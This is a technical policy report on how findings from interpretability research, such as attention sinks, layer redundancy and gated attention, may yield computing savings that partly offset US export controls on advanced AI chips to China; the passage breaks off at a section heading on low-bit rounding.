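# Interpretability findings as a source of AI efficiency under chip export controls

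## Chips, computing costs and interpretability

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour by examining its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the numbers it computes while it works) and the components they form. Much of this research aims at safety, but engineers have also used some of its findings to locate work in language models that contributes little, and to run or build models with less computing. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes China the main example of a compute-constrained state, meaning one whose developers cannot buy as many advanced chips as they want because of export controls. The policy question is how far knowledge of how models work can make up for the chips that such a state cannot buy.

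Chinese developers are looking for substitutes. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) said efficiency was far more central to research in Chinese laboratories than in American ones, "largely out of necessity". He put the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American frontier. He said capital was also a constraint. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Much of the difference in computing power would therefore remain even if the US lifted all its export controls.

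### What the export controls restrict

Under the controls, a firm that wants to sell a listed chip to a Chinese customer must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. The first rules date from 7 October 2022 and covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them, as the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. They restricted a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading supplier, sold Chinese customers versions with slower links between chips.

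In October 2023 the Bureau replaced the link-speed test with one based on "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold was 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area. The same package put two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, and foundries needed a licence to send those firms any chips.

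In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor on an AI chip. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, treats the memory control as a guard against circumvention. A month later, the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in the bureau's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule covered chips and the weights of certain closed models, but the Trump administration never enforced it.

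Policy on individual chips then changed repeatedly. Nvidia had designed the H20 to fall just under the 2023 limits. In April 2025 the administration required an export licence for it anyway, and in July it told Nvidia it would grant the licences. Late that year President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) argue in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* that policy is unstable because the controls take sales away from the companies on which the American lead depends, and those companies lobby for relief.

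The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. Until then the Bureau had presumed it would refuse export license applications for such chips. It now reviews them case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to American users, and that an independent laboratory in the United States will test each shipment.

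*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported in July that more buyers had licences but deliveries were still negligible. By then Beijing was also restricting the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first limited deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licences. It said each company's American allowance was apparently up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reported that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November, while around 600,000 more remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

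Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she did not elaborate on why. China's shortage is thus partly a choice of its own government, which wants domestic firms to depend less on American technology. Efficiency gains help Chinese developers whichever government causes the shortage, but American policy affects only the part that American restrictions cause.

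The other way to get around the controls was to rent chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand filled with chips in the mid-2020s, and how Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy those chips could apparently rent time on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security acted against this in two steps. Its guidance of 31 May 2026, summarised by Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), confirmed that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for controlled chips wherever it is located. The second step was the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since 19 November and also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

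Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to send chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Operators cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the capacity among linked sites. Those that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Computing that serves only commercial recommender systems is exempt. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list.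 Beijing has warned of countermeasures, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails 'great' ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*.

Chinese-made chips took nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to figures Chan cites, and Huawei expected to make 750,000 units of its newest model in 2026. But Chinese foundries cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, and their older equipment yields fewer working chips at a higher cost. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's in processing performance, memory capacity and memory bandwidth.

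### What a chip supplies

Those are separate quantities, and a chip can be strong in one and weak in another. The arithmetic rate is the number of multiplications and additions that the chip performs per second. Memory capacity is the amount of data that it can hold close to the processor. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data move from that memory to the processor. The two Nvidia chips at the centre of the recent decisions differ mainly in the first:

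| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic rate, 16-bit numbers (trillion operations per second) | about 148 | about 989 |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | about 2,370 | about 15,800 |
| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |

The H200 is between six and seven times as fast as the H20 at arithmetic but only a fifth faster at moving data. The 2023 thresholds were based on arithmetic speed, so Nvidia reduced it in the H20 to get under them. The January 2026 rule also caps bandwidth, but for memory capacity it only requires applicants to state the figure. An H20 can be a poor substitute for an H200 or a fairly good one, depending on what a language model is doing with the chip.

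### Transformers in outline

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately and usually contains most of the model's weights. Both parts add their results to the token's vector, so each layer amends what earlier layers produced rather than replacing it.

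The attention part consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token a head computes three short vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the key of that token and of every earlier one, and each comparison produces a score s. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

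The weights are all positive and add up to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results, so a token with a weight of 0.9 dominates the total and one with a weight of 0.001 hardly affects it.

After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change between runs, so the software stores them in the KV cache, which the model rereads for every new token. In many models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values to keep the cache small, so these models have fewer key-value heads than attention heads.

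### What training and use cost

A simple formula approximates the arithmetic needed to train a transformer:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are essentially the weights. For every token of training text, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. Working out how to correct the weights afterwards takes about twice as many, or another 4. In a mixture of experts, where each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks, only the parameters that a token uses count. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention heads, which add substantially to the computation when the texts are very long.

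To illustrate the November threshold, suppose a Chinese company rents 750 H200s for 90 days and runs them at 40% of their top speed, a reasonable rate for a well-run training job. They would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations, enough to train a model of 70 billion parameters on about 5.5 trillion tokens. That would be a serious model, though 750 chips is a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands that Chan reports in American data centres.

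For use, the important formula is the size of the cache:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. A made-up reference model has 64 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, which occupy 2 bytes each. Every token adds 2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 262,144 bytes to the cache, or 256 KiB. A context of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, fills 32 GiB, which is 34.4 gigabytes in the units that chip makers use. Each user with a text of that length needs a separate cache of that size.

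Training is limited mostly by how fast the chips can do arithmetic, because they process large batches of text at once and each weight fetched from memory serves thousands of tokens. Memory capacity also matters, because common training methods keep about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients and the gradients' running averages. Open models with the same shape as the reference model have around 32 billion parameters, so these values alone take up about 512 gigabytes. Holding them takes four H200s, which must then exchange results over fast links.

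Prompt processing, the stage in which a model takes in the user's text before it answers, resembles training in that all the tokens are available at the start and the chip handles them together. At top arithmetic rates, passing a full context of 131,072 tokens through 32 billion parameters takes at least 8.5 seconds on an H200 and nearly a minute on an H20, not counting the comparisons between tokens.

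Token-by-token generation, by contrast, is limited by memory bandwidth. The model cannot begin a token until it has finished the previous one, and for each token the chip must fetch all the weights (64 gigabytes at 16 bits) and the whole cache (34.4 gigabytes at full length). At 4.8 terabytes per second, an H200 needs about 20 milliseconds to fetch them, while the arithmetic takes well under one millisecond, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle. An H20 would be only a sixth slower if the weights and a full cache fit in its memory, but together they slightly exceed its 96 gigabytes.

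Operators gain efficiency by serving many users at once, since each reading of the weights then produces a token for every user. But each conversation needs its own cache. With the weights loaded, an H200 has 77 gigabytes left, enough for the caches of two full-length conversations. A method that halved the size of each cache would make room for four, and each conversation would need less bandwidth.

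### Where interpretability comes in

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do, beyond observing their outputs. This definition includes methods that treat the model as a closed box. The findings that have led to savings in computing come from research on a model's activations, weights and components, so a narrower definition limited to that research fits them better. Mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this research, tries to reverse-engineer the computations that a network has learned. The survey traces this work from early studies of image networks, which found that the first layers detect edges and later ones detect more complex patterns, to studies of individual attention heads in language models. The applications it examines are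 knowledge editing, steering and monitoring, all of which are meant to serve safety, and savings in computing are a by-product.

Interpretability research could produce this by-product because researchers can examine every factor in the cache formula: layers, heads, tokens and the precision of the numbers. If an experiment shows that a model works almost as well without certain heads, or that it hardly uses most of the stored tokens, an engineer knows which factor to reduce. The same holds for the parameters in the training formula, but there the finding has to carry over to the next model, because the developer has already paid to train the one being examined.

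Savings in training are distinct from savings in use, though the two overlap somewhat. A saving in training lets a developer build the same model with fewer chips, or a better model with the same chips. Researchers express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the improvement. A saving in use lets the developer serve more people, or handle longer texts, with a model that already exists. Halving the KV cache, for example, doesn't change the 6 × parameters × tokens operations used to train the model. But operators can move chips they no longer need for serving to training. Savings in use also make reinforcement learning more efficient. In this late stage of training, a model produces many answers and learns from their scores, so much of the work is generation.

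The two kinds of saving also relieve different shortages. Controls that limit arithmetic, like those of 2023, mainly affect training and prompt processing, where a smaller cache helps little. Developers who must rely on Chinese chips are also short of memory capacity and bandwidth, which a smaller cache partly makes up for.

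## When a gain counts as derived from interpretability

Engineers have many ways to shrink a cache or drop part of a model, and most involve measuring what happens inside the model. Whether such a saving derives from interpretability research depends on what counts as interpretability, and experts disagree about that.

### A broad view and a narrow one

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, sets out the broad view in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), an essay written that August for a meeting of researchers. He was answering the complaint that the field has not improved AI models. One of his examples is the discovery of induction heads (attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it), which led to better versions of an alternative to attention that needs less compute, including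 a design called H3. He also makes the much broader claim that all major innovations come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. His main evidence is the long study of attention, including outlier values (internal numbers far larger than those around them) and attention sinks (tokens that receive much attention although their content does not matter). He credits this study with "numerous fundamental improvements". Potts grants that such analysis can be ad hoc and can rely on intuition and experiment, but he still counts it as interpretability.

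Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher and not the Chan who testified to Congress, took the narrow view in a 2023 comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post that presented H3 as a real case of interpretability research speeding up AI progress. Researchers had credited interpretability with advances before, he wrote, but as far as he knew none of these had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He cited the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods which scale with computing power overtake methods that build in human knowledge. He did not conclude that publishing everything was safe, because so few advances last that each case is weak evidence, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

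Potts and Lawrence Chan disagree less than they seem to. An improved alternative to attention can still perform worse than an ordinary transformer, so Potts can count H3 as a success while Chan considers it irrelevant to the frontier. With positional encodings, which let a transformer account for token order, the only dispute is whether to call them a result of interpretability. Potts attributes the newer encodings, which helped make very long contexts possible, to interpretability "in a broad sense". A reply in the thread under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* lists better encodings among the few built-in structures that survived scaling, but does not credit interpretability with them.

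Both positions have weaknesses. Potts advises the field to "book some more concrete wins" in improving models, so he evidently distinguishes the deliberate use of interpretability methods from analysis in general. Lawrence Chan was giving his impression in 2023. The leading companies publish little about their designs, so one of them could be using a finding in a frontier model without outsiders knowing.

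### How far the label stretches

Researchers use even the narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" in at least four ways, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). The strictest use covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms inside the network. A looser technical use covers any study of a model's weights or activations. The other two are cultural. One covers any work from the community that grew up around Chris Olah, who coined the term, and the other covers all interpretability research. Some researchers want a standard stricter than any of these, a complete causal account from input to output. Induction heads would fail it because they explain only one part of the path. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also reserves the term for explanations that are causal and falsifiable. In practice, researchers now often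 classify probing as mechanistic, although the technique is much older than the label (*Unboxing the Black Box*, 2025).

An engineer who wants to remove part of a model needs to know that the model works without it, but seldom needs a causal account of what that part did. Nearly all efficiency work therefore counts as derived from interpretability under a loose definition but not under a strict one.

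The loose one is gaining ground. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, surveyed more than 200 papers on practical uses of mechanistic interpretability. They introduce the field as a search for components and causal mechanisms, but their chapter on efficiency is far more inclusive. Under training it lists methods that fine-tune only a small share of a model's neurons or attention heads, and internal measures that help developers decide when to stop a run. Under use it lists:

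- skipping tokens that contribute little, or dropping their entries from the KV cache;
- keeping a full cache only for retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy relevant information from far back in the text;
- removing or skipping whole layers, or skipping experts in a mixture of experts;
- quantization that stores the more sensitive layers with more bits.

Many of these methods rely on what the survey calls "magnitude analysis", which ranks parts of a model by the size of some internal quantity. One method uses the kurtosis of a layer's weights, a statistic that is high when a few values lie far from the rest, to help decide how many bits the layer gets. Engineers can compute it without learning anything about what the layer does. Zhang and colleagues say coarse methods are practical because tracing causes in fine detail takes a prohibitive amount of compute in models above 100 billion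 parameters. They also propose a benchmark for practical interpretability, but it covers mathematics, safety and knowledge editing, not efficiency, so a method's inclusion on their list doesn't show that it saves much.

Layer removal is the clearest example of the term "interpretability" being stretched. The survey counts layer removal as an application of mechanistic interpretability and cites *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which presents its method as pruning and compares it with other pruning methods.

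Under a workable definition, a gain counts as derived from interpretability if it comes from an explanation of a model's behaviour, even one that covers only part of the causal path. A statistic about the weights does not qualify on its own, because it explains nothing about that behaviour.

### Three tests

Individual cases still need judgement, and three tests help. The lineage test is whether the people who proposed a saving attribute it to a finding about model internals. The method test is whether somebody made that finding by examining internals or by trying variants and measuring the loss (a model's prediction error). The counterfactual test is whether trial and error would have produced the saving anyway, and how soon.

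**Lineage** is the easiest criterion to check, but also the easiest to exaggerate. The team behind Hyena, a successor to H3, wrote that its work "would not have been possible without" earlier research that included mechanistic studies of transformers. That is strong language, but a generous acknowledgement is easy to write. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024) examined citations more systematically, using a graph of 185,384 papers on language processing and related fields. Papers on efficient methods were among those that cited interpretability and analysis research most often. Of the papers from outside that field that drew heavily on its best-known work, over 33% proposed new methods.

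Of the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability work. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability findings probably did not drive the most influential research, even where it cited them. Their category of interpretability work also includes studies of model behaviour that don't examine internals, so research on internals presumably had less influence than these figures suggest.

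The **method** behind a gain can help show whether it came from interpretability when citations leave this unclear. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) replaced part of the feed-forward block with gated versions, in which one set of numbers multiplies another to control how much of it passes through. With a basic gate, the average score on a set of language tests rose from 72.76 to 73.95. Shazeer offered no explanation and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Many modern models now use one of the variants, SwiGLU, but *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the reasons for the improvement as poorly understood. Nobody derived this lasting improvement from an understanding of model internals. That is hard to reconcile with Potts's claim about all major innovations, unless comparing test scores counts as analysis, in which case the claim would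 cover any innovation.

Layer removal is a mixed case. Men and colleagues deleted each layer of a model in turn and measured how much worse it predicted text, which is plain trial and error. But they also compared the vectors that enter each layer with those that leave it:

block influence = 1 − average cosine similarity of a layer's input and output

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so a layer that hardly changes the vectors scores near 0 and is among the first removed. Men and colleagues explain that late layers score low because, in most current models, a token's vector grows as layers add to it while the additions stay about the same size, so each one changes the vector proportionally less. Their derivation strictly holds only for untrained models, though they observed the same pattern in trained ones. They say the redundancy they observed inspired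 the method. Layer removal therefore passes the lineage test and, more narrowly, the method test, although its inventors did not present it as interpretability.

This gain does badly on the **counterfactual** test, because an engineer could probably have found a similar saving within days by trial and error. In one experiment, the team removed 9 of 32 layers. Trying all of the roughly 28 million ways to choose 9 layers would be impractical, but an engineer could delete the layer whose removal does the least harm, test the remaining ones again and repeat. This takes 32 + 31 + … + 24 = 252 short tests and no training. Other researchers had also already proposed merging similar layers or ranking them by a different measure.

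Trial and error can also find an improvement before anyone explains why it works. *Primer* (2021) describes a trial-and-error search for more efficient transformer designs. One of its two main discoveries was a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token's query, key and value with those of its immediate neighbours. The best-known study of induction heads, published the following year, suggests why this might help. To predict what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, a model has to link each token with the one before it.

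Searches of this kind, however, take a lot of compute because they require training many candidate models. A finding that replaces a search is more useful to a developer who is short of chips, at least until someone else publishes the result of the search.

Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners in 2024. Most agreed that progress in language processing over the previous five years would have been slower but not impossible without interpretability and analysis research. Respondents who worked in interpretability and analysis rated its effect lower than outsiders did. Respondents rated the engineering of large language models as the least affected of five areas, and 31% called the research unimportant for it. The survey is poor evidence about what happens inside AI companies, because about 41% of respondents were doctoral students and only one respondent was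 an industry practitioner outside research.

For this test, how soon a gain would have come without the finding matters as much as whether it would have come at all. Suppose a finding lets a company serve its customers with 8,000 chips instead of 10,000. If trial and error would have produced the same saving six months later, the finding saves 1,000 chip-years. If trial and error would have taken five years, the finding saves 10,000.

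Lineage and method together decide whether a saving is an interpretability-derived gain. The counterfactual decides how much it matters that it is one.

### What the export-control worry requires

Some savings will pass all three tests, but that does not show that interpretability research weakens export controls. The worry depends on four links, and each presupposes the ones before it:

1. A finding about model internals yields a saving in computing. The sections on attention sinks and extreme activations, on redundant heads and layers, and on induction heads examine the main candidates.
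2. The saving is large, both in itself and beside what developers gain in other ways. The sections on efficiency methods that do not rest on interpretability and on the gains compared on one scale test this.
3. The saving helps the compute-constrained state more than its rival, which can usually read the same papers. The section on the gap between states takes this up.
4. Withholding the finding would have prevented the saving. The section on withholding research deals with this link, and with the debate about publication that began among safety researchers in 2023.

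The argument depends on all four links holding. If each had a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have a 1 in 16 chance.

The choice of definition also affects the links in opposite ways. On Potts's broad view, the first link is easy to establish, since a great many savings owe something to the study of networks. But a government that wanted to withhold interpretability in that sense would have to withhold most published analysis of how networks behave. A narrow definition covers a body of work small enough to restrict, but few known savings come from that work.

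Layer removal shows how the fourth link can fail even when the first holds. Men and colleagues worked at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' software institute. They measured the layers' redundancy themselves, on models whose weights anyone could download, so American researchers had no finding to withhold.

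## Attention sinks and extreme activations

In most language models, many attention heads give the first token of a text far more weight than any other, whatever that token is. The same token usually carries a few activations at least hundreds of times larger than typical ones. Engineers have used the first finding to shrink the KV cache, and the second to store and process numbers with fewer bits.

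### Why attention collects on the first token

An attention head's softmax weights add up to 1, so the head cannot ignore every token at once. This is a problem when nothing in the earlier text is relevant to the current token. Suppose a head compares such a token with 1,000 others and every score is 0. Each of the 1,000 then has a weight of 0.001, and the head adds the average of 1,000 unrelated values to the current token's vector.

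The head avoids this noise if one token has a high score and a value close to zero. If the first token scores 12 and the other 999 score 0, the first token's weight is exp(12) ÷ (exp(12) + 999), or about 0.994. The others share the remaining 0.006, so the head adds almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that in trained models, the first token's key lies apart from the other keys and its value vector is small. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), Fu, Zeng and colleagues set that vector to exactly zero and lost almost no performance.

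Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They think the first token becomes a sink because every later token can attend to it, while fewer tokens can attend to one in the middle. In Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, the first token of a 4,096-token text often received more than half of all attention, except in the two lowest layers.

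The first author later described the work in MIT Han Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*. He notes that researchers had seen something similar years earlier in the language model BERT, where much of the attention fell on separators and full stops, and had interpreted this as a way for a head to do nothing. He also cites later experiments in which sinks did not form once researchers replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1. Other work he cites suggests that sinks are useful because they limit how much information spreads between tokens, which keeps the tokens distinct.

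### StreamingLLM

The obvious way to limit the cache is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of the latest tokens and drops the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that this can ruin the predictions of a model trained with full attention as soon as the first tokens leave the window. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model's predictions leave open. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 with a window of 1,024 tokens. Keeping the first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing the first 4 tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the position of these tokens matters much more than their content.

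In the softmax example, if the software drops the first token, the other 999 share the whole weight instead of 0.006 of it, and the head's output becomes more than 160 times as large. Heads throughout the model then add noise at full strength. Some models are affected less than others. Falcon-7B, another open model, had a perplexity of 17.9 with a plain window and 12.1 with the first tokens kept.

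Their method, StreamingLLM, needs no retraining:

1. The software keeps the keys and values of the first 4 tokens for good.
2. It also keeps those of the latest tokens, and drops the oldest of them whenever a new one arrives.
3. It numbers positions by place in the cache, not by place in the text. If the cache holds tokens 0, 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8, their positions are 0 to 6 and the next token gets position 7. The model therefore never meets a position beyond those in its training texts.

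Perplexity stayed stable over 4 million tokens in four model families. Xiao and colleagues also gave Llama-2-70B's chat version a long series of science questions as one continuous text. It answered 91.4% of the easier questions correctly, about the same as when it saw each question separately. With a plain window, it answered only 0.1% correctly.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports that StreamingLLM is up to 22.2 times faster per token, but the comparison is with a method that recomputes the keys and values of the entire window for every new token. The paper uses this baseline because it was the only alternative with acceptable quality. An operator could avoid much of that computation by recomputing only occasionally. StreamingLLM is no faster than a plain window of the same size, since the chip reads the same number of tokens.

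On the reference model, 1,024 cached tokens at 256 KiB each take up 256 MiB, which is 1/128 of the 32 GiB needed for a full context. With the weights loaded, an H200 has room for about 286 of these smaller caches, compared with 2 full ones. An H20, which cannot hold even one full cache, has room for about 119. Nearly all of this saving comes from the window. The sinks occupy only 1 MiB, and the finding about them makes the window usable on a model that was not designed for one.

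The model can no longer use the other 130,048 tokens of the context. Xiao and colleagues tested this with questions about earlier lines of a text. With a cache of 2,048 tokens, a Llama-2 model answered 75% of the questions correctly when the answer was 1,840 tokens back, and none when it was 2,300 tokens back. On questions about long stories, StreamingLLM scored 11.6, while cutting out the middle of each document scored 18.7.

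Intel, Hugging Face and Nvidia built the method into their software within a few months, according to MIT Han Lab. It suits long chats in which only recent turns matter. But demand has moved toward agents, programs that work through a task in many steps and need to refer back to early ones. DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese developer, designed its V4.1-Flash model for agents, with contexts of up to a million tokens. To support such work, developers restrict only some layers or parts of the attention to a window, and train the model that way from the start.

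### Sinks built in during training

Xiao and colleagues suspected that models use several ordinary tokens as sinks because training gives them no dedicated one. To test this, they trained small models of 160 million parameters. A model trained with a learned placeholder token at the start of every text needed only that token as a sink, and it did no worse on seven standard tests. Another model used "softmax-off-by-one", the programmer Evan Miller's proposal to add 1 to the softmax denominator so that the attention weights can add up to less than 1. This model still relied on other initial tokens as sinks.

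OpenAI adopted a variant of Miller's formula in gpt-oss, its pair of open models from August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each attention head has one learned number b in the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(b) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

The term exp(b) takes up attention weight but has no value vector, so a head whose scores are all well below b adds almost nothing. The larger model has one b for each of the 64 heads in its 36 layers, or 2,304 of its 117 billion parameters.

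Every other layer of gpt-oss attends only to the latest 128 tokens. The first token soon falls outside this window, and b can then act as a sink in its place. If half the layers of the reference model had such a window, its full-length cache would shrink from 32 GiB to about 16 GiB, and the other half could still attend to the entire text.

The Chinese company Xiaomi provides the best evidence that learned sinks help with this. Earlier attempts to combine very small windows with a few full-attention layers had hurt quality, particularly on long texts. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) says that adding OpenAI's version of the sink improved such models "dramatically", enough to match or beat models with full attention in every layer. Xiaomi presents this as an observation and describes the theory behind it as unsettled.

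DeepSeek uses the same formula in its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) credits the formula to OpenAI and to Xiao and colleagues, and explains that it lets a head's total attention fall to nearly 0. With a context of a million tokens, the cache of these models is about 2% of the size a common design would need. DeepSeek attributes this saving mainly to merging the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, and also to storing most of the numbers in 8 bits. It does not list learned sinks as a reason.

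Xiaomi's result may not carry over to every design. A learned sink plausibly matters most where a small window excludes the first token, and much less where the model can always select that token from the full text.

### Gated attention

Alibaba's Qwen team took a different route. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the output of each head by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token:

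gated output = Y × sigmoid(X·W)

Y is the head's ordinary output, X is the current token's vector, W is a matrix of learned weights, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever the softmax weights are.

A sink does much the same thing indirectly, as Fu and colleagues show. Since the sink's value is close to zero, a head's output can be written as follows:

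output ≈ (1 − weight of the sink) × weighted average of the other tokens' values

The factor in front works as a gate. Fu and colleagues argue that using a real token for this purpose leaves less room to tell relevant tokens from irrelevant ones, especially in long texts, because queries must stay close to that token's key and other keys must stay away from it.

Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants, placing gates at five points in the attention layer, sharing them between heads or keeping them separate, and applying them by multiplication or addition. Most tests used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. The team also trained dense models with 1.7 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The best variant, a separate gate on each head's output, lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. Adding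 the same number of parameters as extra attention heads lowered it only to 5.953. The gate increased running time by less than 2%.

In the 1.7-billion-parameter models, the team narrowed the feed-forward blocks to offset the gate's parameters, and the benefit was smaller. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, perplexity was 6.130 with the gate and 6.180 without it, a difference of 0.8%.

Gating also made training more stable, nearly eliminating sudden jumps in the loss. In one test with a deeper model and a trillion tokens, the ordinary version failed at a learning rate of 0.008 (the learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights). The gated version completed the run with a perplexity of 7.078, against 7.363 for an ordinary model at a safer rate. This helps developers with few chips, because a failed run wastes the computing that went into it.

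The gate also nearly removed the sinks. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activations shrank from about 1,053 to 94 on average. It would be easy to conclude that sinks had been holding the models back, but the other variants suggest otherwise:

| Variant | Perplexity | Attention on first token | Largest activation (average over layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
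| No gate | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate on each head's output | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gate on the values | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Gate that cannot fall below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

The shared gate produced about 85% of the improvement in perplexity, although 30% of the attention still went to the first token. The gate that could not fall below 0.5 left the sinks almost untouched and still produced nearly half of it. Most of the improvement therefore does not depend on removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to two other properties of the gate. It separates two consecutive linear steps that would otherwise amount to a single, rather limited one, and it filters out information irrelevant to the current token.

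Removing sinks may matter more when developers extend a model to longer contexts than it was trained on. Qiu and colleagues extended models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting how the models encode positions. The gated model then scored 58.8 on a test of long-text skills, while the ordinary one scored 31.7. The two had been almost level at 32,000 tokens before the extension. The researchers suspect that sinks adapt poorly to changed position encodings, but they offer no rigorous explanation.

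The version of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025 states that Alibaba uses the gate in its Qwen3-Next models. Raschka, in *gated attention*, counts 12 gated attention layers among the 48 layers of the 80-billion-parameter model. The other 36 use a replacement for attention that needs less compute. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) says Alibaba kept this combination from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. An early preview of Qwen4, released in August 2026, also puts gates on the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

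### Why one huge value ruins low-bit rounding

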